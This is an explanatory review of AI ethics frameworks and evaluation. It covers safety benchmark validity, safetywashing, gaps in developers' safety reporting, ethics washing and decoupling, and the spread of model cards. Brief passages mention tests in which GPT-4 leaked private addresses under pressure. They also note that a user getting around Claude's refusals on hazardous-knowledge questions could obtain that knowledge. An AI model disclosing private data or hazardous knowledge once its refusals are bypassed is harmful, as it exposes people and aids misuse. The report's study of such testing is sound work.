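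Turning even one risk into measurements takes a lot of work. The entry for leaked personal information has two mechanisms with tests, five test procedures, two metrics and two sets of thresholds. A third mechanism, in which one customer's data reaches another customer, has no test yet. The full taxonomy has 70 risks at this level, so covering them all in the same detail would take about 350 procedures and 140 sets of thresholds. So far the company has run the whole process on public data for selected risks in two areas, privacy and fairness.

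Eticas discloses the thresholds in this example, which it calls a first attempt, but keeps most of the others private as part of what it sells. An outsider can check that the E follows from the company's rules, but couldn't check the grades for most other risks. Eticas also has a commercial interest in claiming that almost all other taxonomies only list risks. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) independently supports a milder version of that claim. It found that researchers have mostly released taxonomies as research papers, without the standard data formats that would let software link a test result to an entry.

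### Measures without a pass mark

Researchers have invented hundreds of metrics, but they seldom explain which results indicate a problem. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures from 257 computing papers, mostly from 2017 to 2023. Only 213 measures (27%) came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of those papers discussed where to set the threshold.

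Fairness has a clearer threshold than most principles. A common rule of thumb is that a disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most advantaged group's, so the bank model described earlier, with its ratio of 0.67, would fail. The criteria for transparency include statements such as that a good explanation should be "sparse", without defining how short it must be. Thresholds are hard to set partly because an error rate that is tolerable in a voice-controlled music player would be alarming in software that transcribes emergency calls. But a team without any threshold can measure a problem and then ship the product regardless of the result.

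The measures also concentrate on what is easy to measure. About 90% concern fairness, transparency, privacy or trust, and the rest cover seven other principles, including dignity and responsibility. More than half assess the model, and very few assess the whole system that people use. Most of those few measure energy use and emissions, which are easier to add up across a system than unfairness is.

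Rismani and colleagues found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced. One metric in their collection, the HONEST score, gives the proportion of a model's sentence completions that contain offensive language, but not who read them or what happened next. The score is still useful, because a developer shouldn't have to wait for someone to be hurt before fixing a model that produces insults, but nobody knows how much harm a ten-point improvement would prevent.

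### Tests that measure something else

A test can have a precise metric and a firm threshold and still not measure the concept it is meant to measure. Social scientists call how well it does so **construct validity**. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses this idea to explain several well-known failures of automated systems. The British benefits system, for instance, estimated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages that arrived during a one-month period. The system added the wages correctly, but someone who received a £1,000 monthly salary on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month instead of £1,000, and lose benefits.

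COMPAS, the software American courts use to predict reoffending, has a less obvious version of the same problem. Its makers defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Police don't catch everyone who reoffends, and they watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others, so a prediction of arrest partly reflects how an area is policed.

Jacobs and Wallach argue that the same confusion underlies disputes over fairness metrics. More mathematics won't settle which of the bank model's two conflicting results matters, because the metrics are based on different ideas of what fairness requires. Presenting this dispute about values as a technical one makes it harder for the bank's applicants to take part.

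Machine learning researchers tend to go straight from a broad concept to a test, according to Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*. They propose adding a stage in between, where researchers write down exactly what they mean by the concept. For privacy, that might be "the model should not give a person's contact details to anyone the person hasn't shared them with". In a later version of the argument, *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), they add that this stage lets people without technical training join the debate, since a privacy lawyer can object to that definition without knowing how to run a test.

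The Eticas example shows why the stage matters. The company describes the mechanism as information reaching another party, but the metric counts how often the address appears in the model's output. If the only person reading the output is the one who typed the address, nobody loses any privacy. The 84% is good evidence that the model fails to withhold private information under pressure, but how often that would expose someone depends on the product around the model.

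For *Measuring what Matters* (a different paper from Rismani and colleagues'), Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the benchmark papers, 78% defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53% presented any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Without these, readers can mistake luck for progress, because two equally good models could easily score 81% and 83% on a 100-question test. The percentages cover benchmarks of all kinds, not just safety, and are approximate because reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them assessed the same paper.

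The best evidence on safety benchmarks comes from Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and dropped eight that gave unreliable or nearly identical scores. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, a model that ranks high on one should usually rank high on the other. This held fairly well for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge. For bias and for refusing harmful requests, the correlation between two benchmarks with the same label was often close to zero or negative.

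A model's ranking sometimes depended more on how a test was designed than on what it was supposed to measure. A model's gender bias ranking on one benchmark was much closer to its racial bias ranking on that benchmark than to its gender bias ranking on a different one. Benchmarks that used a language model to grade answers also tended to give similar results, even if they were supposed to measure different things.

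Low agreement between bias benchmarks doesn't prove that they are bad. Desai and colleagues draw a comparison with the Apgar score for newborn babies, which combines five signs that need not rise and fall together. Bias may be similar, and two tests could each measure a different part of it. But then a good score on one is little evidence of a good score on the other, and a company that reports a single bias benchmark has tested a small part of what most readers understand by "bias".

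Even a single score can be ambiguous. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and a low score is meant to be reassuring. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer 666 of 1,000 questions, and they counted the refusals as wrong answers. A model that lacks dangerous knowledge could therefore get the same score as one that has it but refuses to share it. The second model poses a different risk, because a user who gets around its refusals can obtain that knowledge.

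### Scores that rise with general ability

BBQ, the social bias benchmark introduced earlier, produces both a bias score and an accuracy score. Developers more often report accuracy, which is just the share of right answers. One question describes Maria and John going to the gym together and asks who is strong, without giving enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that is bad at reasoning.

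Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other bias benchmarks. So as models get better at reasoning, their BBQ accuracy is likely to rise even if nobody has worked on bias.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, had already found this pattern in many safety benchmarks. They combined 12 capability tests into one general score for each model, then checked how closely safety benchmark scores followed it. MT-Bench, which developers use to test how well a chatbot's answers match human preferences, had a correlation of 0.79 with general capability and 0.80 with the computing power used in training. (A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures rank the models in exactly the same order.) They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. A company could train a larger model, point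 to the better score and claim progress on safety without doing any safety work.

Ren and colleagues accept that more capable models may really be safer in some ways. A model that understands its instructions will cause fewer accidents than one that doesn't, and users benefit whatever the reason. But they argue that a benchmark whose scores closely track capability can't show whether safety research achieved anything beyond what a bigger model would have brought anyway. They also warn that a low correlation with capability doesn't guarantee a good benchmark, since a test that produced random scores would have one too.

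These problems also appear in newer models. Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis separately for models released before October 2024 and those released since. BBQ accuracy correlated with reasoning performance in both groups, and the gap in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks was wider among the newer models.

### Few public benchmarks reach a model release

The number of public tests has grown quickly. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) found 144 open datasets for evaluating or improving the safety of language models, published between June 2018 and December 2024. Nine appeared by the end of 2020, 16 in 2021, 17 in 2022, 43 in 2023 and 59 in 2024. The count covers only text datasets and uses a broad definition of safety, so it includes 33 datasets on bias. More than half of the 2024 datasets reused material from older ones, so the number of original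 tests grew more slowly.

Röttger and colleagues read the release documents for 29 leading models as of July 2024 to see which datasets developers used. Developers reported quantitative safety results for 16 of the models and none for the other 13. They used just 14 of the open datasets, six of them only once. This count is slightly unfair, since developers couldn't have used datasets that came out after their models. Even so, the five most used datasets all dated from 2020 or 2022, although more than two-thirds of the open datasets came out after 2022. The most popular were TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods and was used in eight releases, and BBQ, used in six.

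Familiarity may explain some of this, because a new score means more to readers if they can compare it with old ones. Developers also had no accepted way to tell which new datasets were good. Röttger and colleagues suggest adapting BetterBench, a 2024 set of best practices for every stage of a benchmark's life.

More shared tests have become available since then. Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index reports favorably on two new ones, HELM Safety and AIR-Bench. A third, AILuminate, rates models in ordinary use and under attack. Several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse under attack, much as GPT-4 did in the Eticas example.

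AI developers report fewer results for safety than for capability. The 2026 AI Index looked at which results developers had reported for seven prominent models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, on nine capability benchmarks and nine for safety and responsible AI. Of 63 possible results of each kind, developers had reported 36 for capability and five for safety and responsible AI. Three of those five were for Claude Opus 4.5, and four models had none. The Index had noted a similar gap in each of the previous two years.

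Desai and colleagues compiled a similar list of recent releases. Of the ten latest, from August 2025 to March 2026, four reported a safety benchmark. Three of those four reported BBQ accuracy, and two of the three reported no other bias benchmark. So the bias test that developers publish most often mainly tracks reasoning ability. None of the ten reported TruthfulQA, the most popular in 2024.

### What a missing score can prove

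Developers can fairly reply that they test their models in other ways. Of the 16 releases with safety results in Röttger and colleagues' review, 11 relied at least partly on undisclosed data, and three of those (Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Phi 3) used nothing else. Anyone looking only for scores on public datasets would have wrongly concluded that these three models were untested. The AI Index also acknowledges that developers run internal evaluations and try to provoke their own models into misbehaving. Companies also test for dangerous capabilities under their own safety policies.

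A blank in a table may not mean that the developer published nothing, because any search for a fixed set of benchmark names will miss some results. The AI Index shows no safety benchmarks for xAI's Grok 4.1, but Desai and colleagues list two, WMDP and a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They list none for GPT-5.2, but the AI Index lists StrongREJECT, which was not among the 56 benchmarks they studied.

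Developers also have good reasons to prefer a private test. Public questions can end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well because they have memorized the answers. Many popular datasets test how a model finishes a sentence, which is not how people use chatbots, and 78% of the open datasets are only in English. A developer that replaced BBQ accuracy with a realistic private test of how its product treats different users would probably learn more about bias.

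But nobody outside the company could tell whether it had done that or had just stopped testing for bias. AI companies in general have been disclosing less. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades companies on how much they reveal about their models, rose from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

Even a published result can mislead if the company leaves out how it got there. If the developer of the GPT-4 version in the Eticas example had run only the first of the three procedures, it could have truthfully announced that the model disclosed no email addresses in testing. A company can keep its questions secret and still publish the mechanism it tested, how much pressure it applied, how many trials it ran and what it had decided in advance to count as a failure. Readers could then at least tell whether a result of zero disclosures came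 from an easy test or a hard one.

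## Why is a new framework easier to produce than to test or adopt?

A small team can write a framework from published papers without asking anyone's permission. To test it, the team needs access to a company, and the company has to change how it works to adopt it. These extra requirements probably explain much of the shortage of tests. They explain less about principle sets, because governments and companies wrote nearly half of them and didn't need academic publications. Critics and researchers have offered four other explanations, more than one of which can apply to the same framework: AI development lacks the institutions that enforce medical ethics, frameworks make organisations look legitimate, they help companies put off regulation, and new technologies need new guidance.

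### What a framework costs to write

*Responsible AI: The Good, The Bad, The AI* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2026) offers a recent example, the Paradox-based Responsible AI Governance framework (PRAIG). It draws on 88 papers, selected from 2,341 screened after a search of six databases. Twelve experts then rated the framework on seven-point scales, giving it 6.1 for internal consistency and 5.4, its lowest score, for practical utility. The scores are good, but they are based on what the experts expect to happen. Testing whether products actually change would take a trial with dozens of teams, like the one sketched earlier.

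Testing a framework in a company requires much more from the company than an interview does, and even interviews can be hard to get. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. Many of the others declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from their company's lawyers.

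Writing a framework is also safer for an academic career than testing one. Researchers who write one can be fairly sure of having something to publish, whereas a test may find no effect, and journals tend to prefer positive results. But a null result can still attract attention, as it did when McNamara and colleagues tested a code of ethics.

The gap between principles and practice can become a reason to write another framework. PRAIG's creators cite it as their motivation. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI* draws on interviews with more than 20 leaders and specialists, including a data scientist whose employer had a fairness toolkit but no guidance on when to use it. "So we don't," the data scientist said. The article then proposes its own five-part framework, SHARP. Some of the advice comes from companies that already follow it, such as one that built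 an ethics checklist into its software release process. SHARP may well be useful, but it also gives busy managers another framework to consider.

Academic credit can't explain most principle sets, though, because few of them come from academic institutions.

### Health research has the same problem

Implementation science, which studies how to get research findings and proven treatments into routine health care, has produced a similar surplus of frameworks without any involvement from AI companies.

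*Scoping review identifies significant number of knowledge translation theories, models, and frameworks* (Strifler, Cardoso and colleagues, 2018) found 159 theories, models and frameworks in 596 studies of attempts to put evidence about cancer and other chronic diseases into practice. Researchers had used 60% of them only once, and 87% in five studies or fewer. The remaining 21 or so must account for at least nearly half of all uses, because the others account for at most 310 (about 95 with one use each and 43 with at most five) and 596 studies need at least 596 uses. The true share of neglected frameworks is probably higher, because the count excludes any that nobody used, but a framework with one use in this search may have had others elsewhere in medicine.

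*A scoping review of implementation science theories, models, and frameworks* (Wang, Wong and colleagues, 2023) assessed the quality of 143 of them. The collection scored 75 out of 100 for usability and 47 for testability. About three quarters had some empirical support, but this was usually a case study or a literature review, and developers had often used that review to build the framework. PRAIG would probably count as having empirical support under that standard.

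Only 19% of the 143 stated an explicit hypothesis, assumption or proposition. If a framework makes no predictions, no result could show it to be wrong, so better access to hospitals or companies wouldn't help researchers test it.

Later reviews found similar problems. *Charting progress in learning health systems* counted 145 models and frameworks for health systems that learn from their own data, and 45% of them drew on an established theory. *Opportunities to Improve the Implementation of Relational Health Interventions* reviewed programmes for children and families and found that none of the randomised trials reported using an established implementation framework.

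Medicine produces far more frameworks than it uses, despite its long experience with trials, so a field can have such a surplus without any ethics washing. The surplus in AI therefore seems less unusual, at least for frameworks that researchers write. Sets of AI principles correspond instead to medicine's professional codes of ethics, and AI compares much less favorably there.

### What medicine has and AI development lacks

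The American Medical Association published its code of ethics in 1847 and has revised it as medicine and social values changed, rather than leaving doctors to choose among 200 codes. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) accepts that AI principles closely resemble those of medical ethics, but argues that AI development lacks four things that helped the medical principles work.

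Medicine has a common aim, the patient's health, and doctors have a formal duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers at private companies owe their main duty to shareholders, and the person whose loan application a model rejects isn't the customer. Medicine also has a long professional history in which disasters led to specific rules. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the US Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses that included the Tuskegee syphilis study.

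The other two differences between medicine and AI development are in how principles are applied and enforced. Ethics committees and professional boards apply medicine's principles to difficult cases, and the results become precedents that doctors can use. AI development has no equally proven method. Medicine also has licensing and disciplinary bodies that can punish a doctor for negligence, whereas nobody needs a licence to build a model. This system would be hard to copy exactly, because large teams build AI systems and may never learn whom a particular design choice harmed.

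Mittelstadt's argument is mainly about why principles go unused, but it may also help explain why there are so many. No professional body has the authority to choose one set for all AI developers and withdraw the rest, so every organisation can publish its own.

Mittelstadt's argument relies on a comparison of two professions, and some findings from regulated industries complicate it. As noted earlier, some fairness-testing rules in finance and healthcare had hardly any staff to support them. Privacy has laws, senior officers and an established profession, yet the legal scholar Ari Waldman found that technology companies kept their privacy staff away from product decisions and produced extensive documentation instead of real protection. Institutions like those Mittelstadt describes may be necessary, but companies can apparently have several of them and still change little.

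### Policies for an outside audience

The privacy departments Waldman describes are an example of **symbolic compliance**, which means adopting policies, documents or committees that satisfy a demand without changing decisions or outcomes. The sociologist Lauren Edelman earlier described the same pattern in American employers' responses to civil rights law.

Meyer and Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many formal structures because society expects them. A company with the expected policies and departments looks legitimate, which helps it attract resources and survive. If those structures would interfere with its ordinary work, it can keep the two apart, which is known as **decoupling**. Ali and colleagues illustrate this with school principals who introduce a policy to improve teaching but are rarely in the classroom to see whether teachers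 follow it.

In 1983 Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell added an account of how organisations in the same field come to resemble one another as practices spread. Companies copy their rivals when they are unsure what to do. They also answer to the same regulators and hire people with the same training. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* warns that researchers often mistook the resemblance for the cause of the spread rather than its result. *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes how new firms improve their chances of survival by looking legitimate to investors and regulators, which they can do by complying with only some of the field's norms.

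Decoupling can happen even when staff follow a policy faithfully, if the policy has little connection with the outcome, as with the engineers who filled in a documentation template on the afternoon before each launch. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, whose work Ali and colleagues draw on, argue that this kind of decoupling has become more common because outsiders now see an ignored policy as a moral failure. They expect it most where outcomes are hard to measure, as they are for fairness. That would fit the interview studies since 2023, in which more practitioners use checklists and some fear that the work is becoming box-ticking.

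The best evidence for decoupling in AI comes from Ali and colleagues' interviews with ethics workers, whose job is to prevent it. The workers found most product teams friendly and willing to help. But the teams' managers rewarded launches and measurable gains, and their metrics didn't capture harms that had been prevented. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that ethics workers relied on. In another survey that Ali and colleagues cite, 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that were never carried out, though for some auditors this may have happened only once.

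In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at US technology companies. Many had made ethics reviews or documentation a normal part of releasing a product, but the products often stayed the same because ethics staff had no authority over them. Interviewees made much more progress on concerns they could present as legal risks or product defects than on other harms.

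Ethics staff know which of their recommendations failed, but they may not hear about an engineer who read a guideline and avoided a problem, so their accounts probably understate the influence of frameworks somewhat. These accounts also suggest that a policy that a company adopted for appearances can become useful later, because an employee can point to it and ask why a product breaks it.

### Ethics washing and ethics shopping

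A more cynical explanation is that companies publish frameworks because they know the frameworks will change little. Floridi (2019), in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*, lists several ways to do this. "Ethics shopping" means picking principles from the many available to justify what an organisation already does. "Bluewashing" means making an organisation look more ethical than it is, and "ethics lobbying" means using ethics to delay or weaken legislation. Ben Wagner had similarly argued in 2018 that ethics could serve as an escape from regulation.

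If ethics shopping is common, the growth in frameworks sustains itself, because each new one gives companies more to choose from. An adviser told MIT Sloan Management Review, "Companies define principles based on what they're already doing." *The uselessness of AI ethics* (Munn, 2022) suggests that companies may not need to shop around, since they can define a single vague principle to suit their products. It also describes an outside council that Google announced in 2019 to check its projects against its AI principles. The council would have had no power to stop a project.

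These examples show that a company could benefit from an empty framework, but not how often companies set out to write one. MIT Sloan Management Review found that some frameworks existed only for show, but concluded that the main barrier was that principles are hard to put into practice. Many of its interviewees were executives and ethics officers, who might have reason to prefer that explanation.

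A scorecard of company promises has a similar limitation, because its scores depend on what companies disclose. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the US government. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and the average was 53%. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. But a company with excellent security that disclosed nothing about it would also score zero, and companies may have good reason to keep security details private.

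*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how the gap could arise without deception. An AI vendor decides how much evidence about its system to provide and how much to spend on preventing harm. A customer requires a minimum amount of evidence before buying, then decides how closely to monitor the system. The vendor can face a penalty only if harm occurs and somebody has evidence of it. Evidence beyond the minimum would cost money and help the regulator, so the vendor provides only the minimum. It prevents only as much harm as the threat of a penalty makes worthwhile.

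In their worked example, harm has a 60% chance of occurring if the vendor does nothing to prevent it.

| Situation | Chance of harm |
|---|---|
| Switching vendors is expensive, no independent audits | 37% |
| Switching is cheaper, no independent audits | 27% |
| Switching is cheaper, strong independent audits | 0% |

When switching is expensive, customers gain little from discovering a problem, so they monitor less and harm increases. The table understates the effect of the audits, because under the same equations, audits of that strength would reduce harm to zero even if switching stayed expensive.

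The numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes that vendors care only about sales, costs and penalties. It also describes a visible requirement that, unlike most lists of principles, gives regulators some useful evidence. But researchers could test its prediction that independent audits lead vendors to prevent more harm, including harm to locked-in customers, while longer documentation that the vendor controls achieves much less.

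### New problems and old frameworks

Some new frameworks cover things the old ones don't. *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025) points out that the EU drafted its Digital Services Act and AI Act before generative AI became prominent, so both laws may not handle its effects well. Similarly, a general principle of transparency can't replace a technical standard for recording where a photograph or video came from.

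Even so, they think AI frameworks could borrow much more from what already exists. Under the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should judge the severity of a harm by how many people it affects, how grave it is and whether anyone can put it right. Those criteria apply to a chatbot as well as to a factory. The AI Risk Management Framework that NIST published in 2023 didn't refer to the UN principles, which led the US State Department to publish a third framework in 2024 to connect AI risk management with human rights. The government later archived it. Three of the paper's five authors work at Google, which would benefit from fewer overlapping requirements, but researchers and regulators could save effort in the same way.

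Frameworks also accumulate because nobody is responsible for withdrawing old ones when newer ones replace them. The total keeps growing even if users need only the latest ones. The OECD avoided this by revising the original text of its principles.

### Are principles useless?

Munn thinks AI ethics principles are ineffective for three reasons. They are meaningless because people can't agree on what words such as "fairness" require. They are isolated because the technology industry and the degree courses that supply its staff largely ignore ethics. And they are toothless because nothing happens to a company that breaks them. Besides the experiment by McNamara and colleagues, Munn cites interviews at five companies in which every participant called ethics important but none said their development work took it into account. Munn also considers principles a dangerous distraction because they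 take money and people away from better work, such as auditing.

Defenders of guidelines reply that Munn generalises from weak examples. One set of guidelines contains more than 70 requirements, including one that developers balance a system's accuracy against how well people can understand its decisions. It suggests that explanations matter more in policing, while accuracy may matter more in health care. Some vagueness is also useful, because the bank described earlier can't satisfy every fairness metric at once. A guideline can reasonably let the bank choose and require it to explain its choice. A guideline can also supply the content of a standard or law that somebody else enforces.

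Another defence is that principles shape a profession's culture. "Do no harm" gives doctors few instructions, but it affects what they notice and what they would be ashamed to do. The principle of respect for patients' autonomy helped change doctors' assumption that they knew best. If AI principles work the same way, attitudes should change before decisions do. The practitioners Vaast interviewed twice came to see AI ethics as more important, though other events between the interviews, including the release of ChatGPT, may have contributed.

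Munn's evidence counts against the most direct way that principles might work, in which a developer reads them and then decides differently. It offers little evidence about slower effects through law or professional culture. The point about wasted effort holds only if the people who write principles would otherwise do something more useful, which is plausible for an engineer and less so for a diplomat. O'Hara (2026), in *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics*, is also sceptical, calling AI ethics a "growing cottage industry" and observing that there are no ethics of printing or hammers. But medicine has its own branch of ethics, which few people would want to abolish.

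The repetition among principle sets may also have been useful. *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) compared several prominent sets and found so much overlap that it could reduce them to five principles. Four are the traditional principles of medical ethics (doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice), and the fifth, "explicability", covers explaining how a system works and who is responsible for it. Negotiation is easier when governments already use the same words, which may help explain why the G20 leaders could take up the OECD's principles so quickly.

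Mittelstadt doubts that shared vocabulary amounts to real agreement, because conflicts over a word like "fairness" only become clear when someone has to apply it. Shared vocabulary probably helps governments reach a first agreement, but it doesn't help a bank choose a metric. Allison-Hope and colleagues also warn that a company working in many countries may face a series of slightly different requirements.

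### What would count against each explanation

| Explanation | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Cost and credit | Researchers with free access to companies and guaranteed publication still write new frameworks instead of testing old ones |
| Missing institutions | AI teams that answer to licensing bodies and ethics committees ignore principles as often as other teams do |
| Legitimacy | Companies put as much effort into measures that outsiders never see as into those they publish |
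| Strategy | Companies often adopt principles that rule out their own profitable products |
| Real need | New frameworks mostly repeat old ones, and people in the sectors they address keep using the old ones |

Nobody has run most of these comparisons, but existing evidence rules out some of the stronger claims. Health research shows that a surplus of frameworks can arise without ethics washing, though ethics washing may have added to the surplus in AI. Cost and credit explain the growth of academic frameworks much better than that of principle sets. Real need must explain some of the growth, since no document from 2018 could have given detailed advice about today's generative AI, but it doesn't explain why so many general principle sets say similar things.

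On adoption, the evidence for decoupling is fairly good, because ethics workers at many companies describe the same lack of authority. But a shortage of time and money, which Deng and colleagues found in most studies of practitioners, can look the same from outside. A company could tell whether it had decoupling or a shortage by giving its ethics team a generous budget. If the team then ran more reviews but the products stayed the same, money was not the main problem.

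Legitimacy and strategy are much harder to tell apart. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) distinguishes ethics washing from genuine action by whether principles and policies turn into regular practice. An outsider can therefore identify ethics washing without guessing at motives, but the term describes the gap between principles and practice without explaining it. One company may publish principles because its rivals have, and another to try to head off a law, and both may end up with the same document, the same committee and an unchanged product. To distinguish their motives, researchers would need internal records from when each company chose its principles, showing, for example, whether it dropped one that would have blocked a launch.

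## Why did model cards spread when similar proposals did not?

Model cards probably spread mainly because Hugging Face, the largest public collection of AI models, puts the label "Model Card" on whatever description a model's owner uploads. A card there can be a single line, and the site doesn't check what it contains. More than a million models now have cards, but few cards report how well a model works for different groups of people, which is what the format's inventors most wanted to see.

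### A short document for every model

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, asked anyone who releases a trained model to publish a one- or two-page description with it. They proposed nine sections:

- model details, such as the developer, version and licence
- intended use, including uses to avoid
- factors that may affect performance, such as a person's age or the lighting in a photograph
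- metrics, and the reasons for choosing them
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses, with separate results for each factor
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

At the time, developers mostly compared models by their overall test scores. Mitchell and colleagues wanted results for each group of people and for combinations of groups. To explain why combinations matter, they describe a failed lawsuit against General Motors in 1976. The judges reasoned that the company could not have discriminated against Black women, because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the women were white and the Black workers were men, so separate figures for sex and race would have hidden the problem.

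Their sample card for a smile detector shows how a developer might use such results. When the model labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. The card also warned against using the model to detect emotions. A developer could conclude that the model was good enough to find cheerful moments in a photo album, but a poor choice for a product with many older users.

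Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for a wide range of readers, including developers, policymakers and people affected by a model, who might use its card to seek a remedy. They also gave developers a selfish reason to write cards, since a card helps potential users choose a model. But they warned that a card's accuracy depends on its author's integrity, and they also recommended outside audits.

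Several similar proposals appeared at about the same time.

| Proposal | What it describes | Signs of use or further development |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | One trained model | About 1.25 million cards on Hugging Face in 2025 |
| Datasheet for datasets | A dataset's purpose, contents, collection and recommended uses | Some academic datasets; pilots at Microsoft, Google and IBM |
| Data statement | A dataset of human language | A guide for writers in 2021 |
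| Dataset nutrition label | A dataset's quality, in the style of a food label | A second version in 2022 |
| IBM FactSheet | An AI service | A method for deciding what each one should cover |

The pilots are reported in a later version of *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). The signs in the last three rows show only that people kept working on the formats. Actual use is hard to count because no site like Hugging Face displays these documents beside every dataset or service. Google's later format for datasets also began on a small scale, and *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) drew its lessons from a little over 20 finished examples.

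Mitchell and colleagues suggested that any of the other four documents could accompany a model card to describe the data, so model cards could succeed without replacing the other proposals.

### A label on every page

Software projects usually include a README, a text file that introduces the project to new users. Hugging Face displays each model's README under the heading "Model Card" (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023, *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*). The site also offers a template and training materials, but model owners can ignore both.

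GitHub, the code-sharing website, gives some idea of how model cards fared without that heading. Bhat and colleagues searched it and found only 24 projects that used model cards, just one of which used Google's free toolkit for making them. At about the same time, Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues counted 21,902 cards on Hugging Face in *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023).

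The difference in content was much smaller. Bhat and colleagues compared 50 Hugging Face cards with 30 GitHub READMEs that never mentioned model cards, and found that they covered a similar amount of the recommended information. GitHub developers who had chosen to use the model card format wrote fuller documents. So the heading greatly increased the number of documents called model cards without making the typical description more complete.

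Dataset documentation also became more common once the same site had a place for it. In July 2022, 28% of the datasets on Hugging Face had a dataset card, compared with 40% of models that had a model card. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) found documentation for 31% of datasets as of March 2023. Dataset cards contain much of the same information as datasheets, so this is further evidence that the platform mattered more than anything special about model cards.

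Model cards probably also spread partly because they can take almost no time to write. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found cards for 67% of 1.86 million models, and the shortest was 11 characters long. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by contrast, acknowledges that writing a datasheet will always take time and that companies will have to change how they work.

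Many owners don't have to write the card themselves. A large share of the models on Hugging Face are modified versions of other models, and some of the software for modifying them also produces a card. About 30% of these derivative models have cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". On average, the original model's card is about twice as long as the derivative's.

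Large developers also made cards a familiar part of model releases. Google, Nvidia and Salesforce published them for some of their models, and the company cards that Bhat and colleagues read were among the most complete. In its card for a model that detects people in images, Nvidia warned of problems with objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, poor lighting and people more than 20% hidden. Other cards were weaker, including one in which Salesforce said it had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data. Most participants in the fairness toolkit study described earlier made the same mistake.

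Some AI companies now publish **system cards**, which describe a product as people use it, including the safeguards around the model. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed the documents for five leading models. OpenAI's document for GPT-5 covers attempts by outside organisations to make the model misbehave, as well as biological and cybersecurity risks. Anthropic's document for Claude 4.5 covers the model's possible welfare. These documents are much longer than two pages, and many of the risks they discuss were not in the 2018 proposal.

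### What people write in them

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the contents of the 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face in October 2022, using keywords to identify the sections in each. At the time, 43% of the models on Hugging Face had a card.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
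| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

So the typical card described how the model was trained but not how well it worked or when it might fail. The share of cards with a section on limitations was also falling. Even the evaluation sections usually gave a single result for the whole test set, a practice Mitchell and colleagues had hoped to change.

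Sections on ethical considerations were even rarer. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues read a random sample of 378 cards and found only one (0.3%) that had such a section.

Mamirov and colleagues' more recent study of 100 Hugging Face cards had more encouraging results. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needed. Roughly 60% mentioned bias and fairness, although often superficially. Only about a fifth covered interpretability, or ways to understand how the model reaches its outputs. Cards that leave this out are still consistent with the original proposal, which mentioned interpretability only as an optional extra.

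Mamirov and colleagues don't explain how they chose their 100 cards, and they counted a topic as present even if the card only touched on it, so the rise in evaluation coverage from 15% to over 90% does not show progress.

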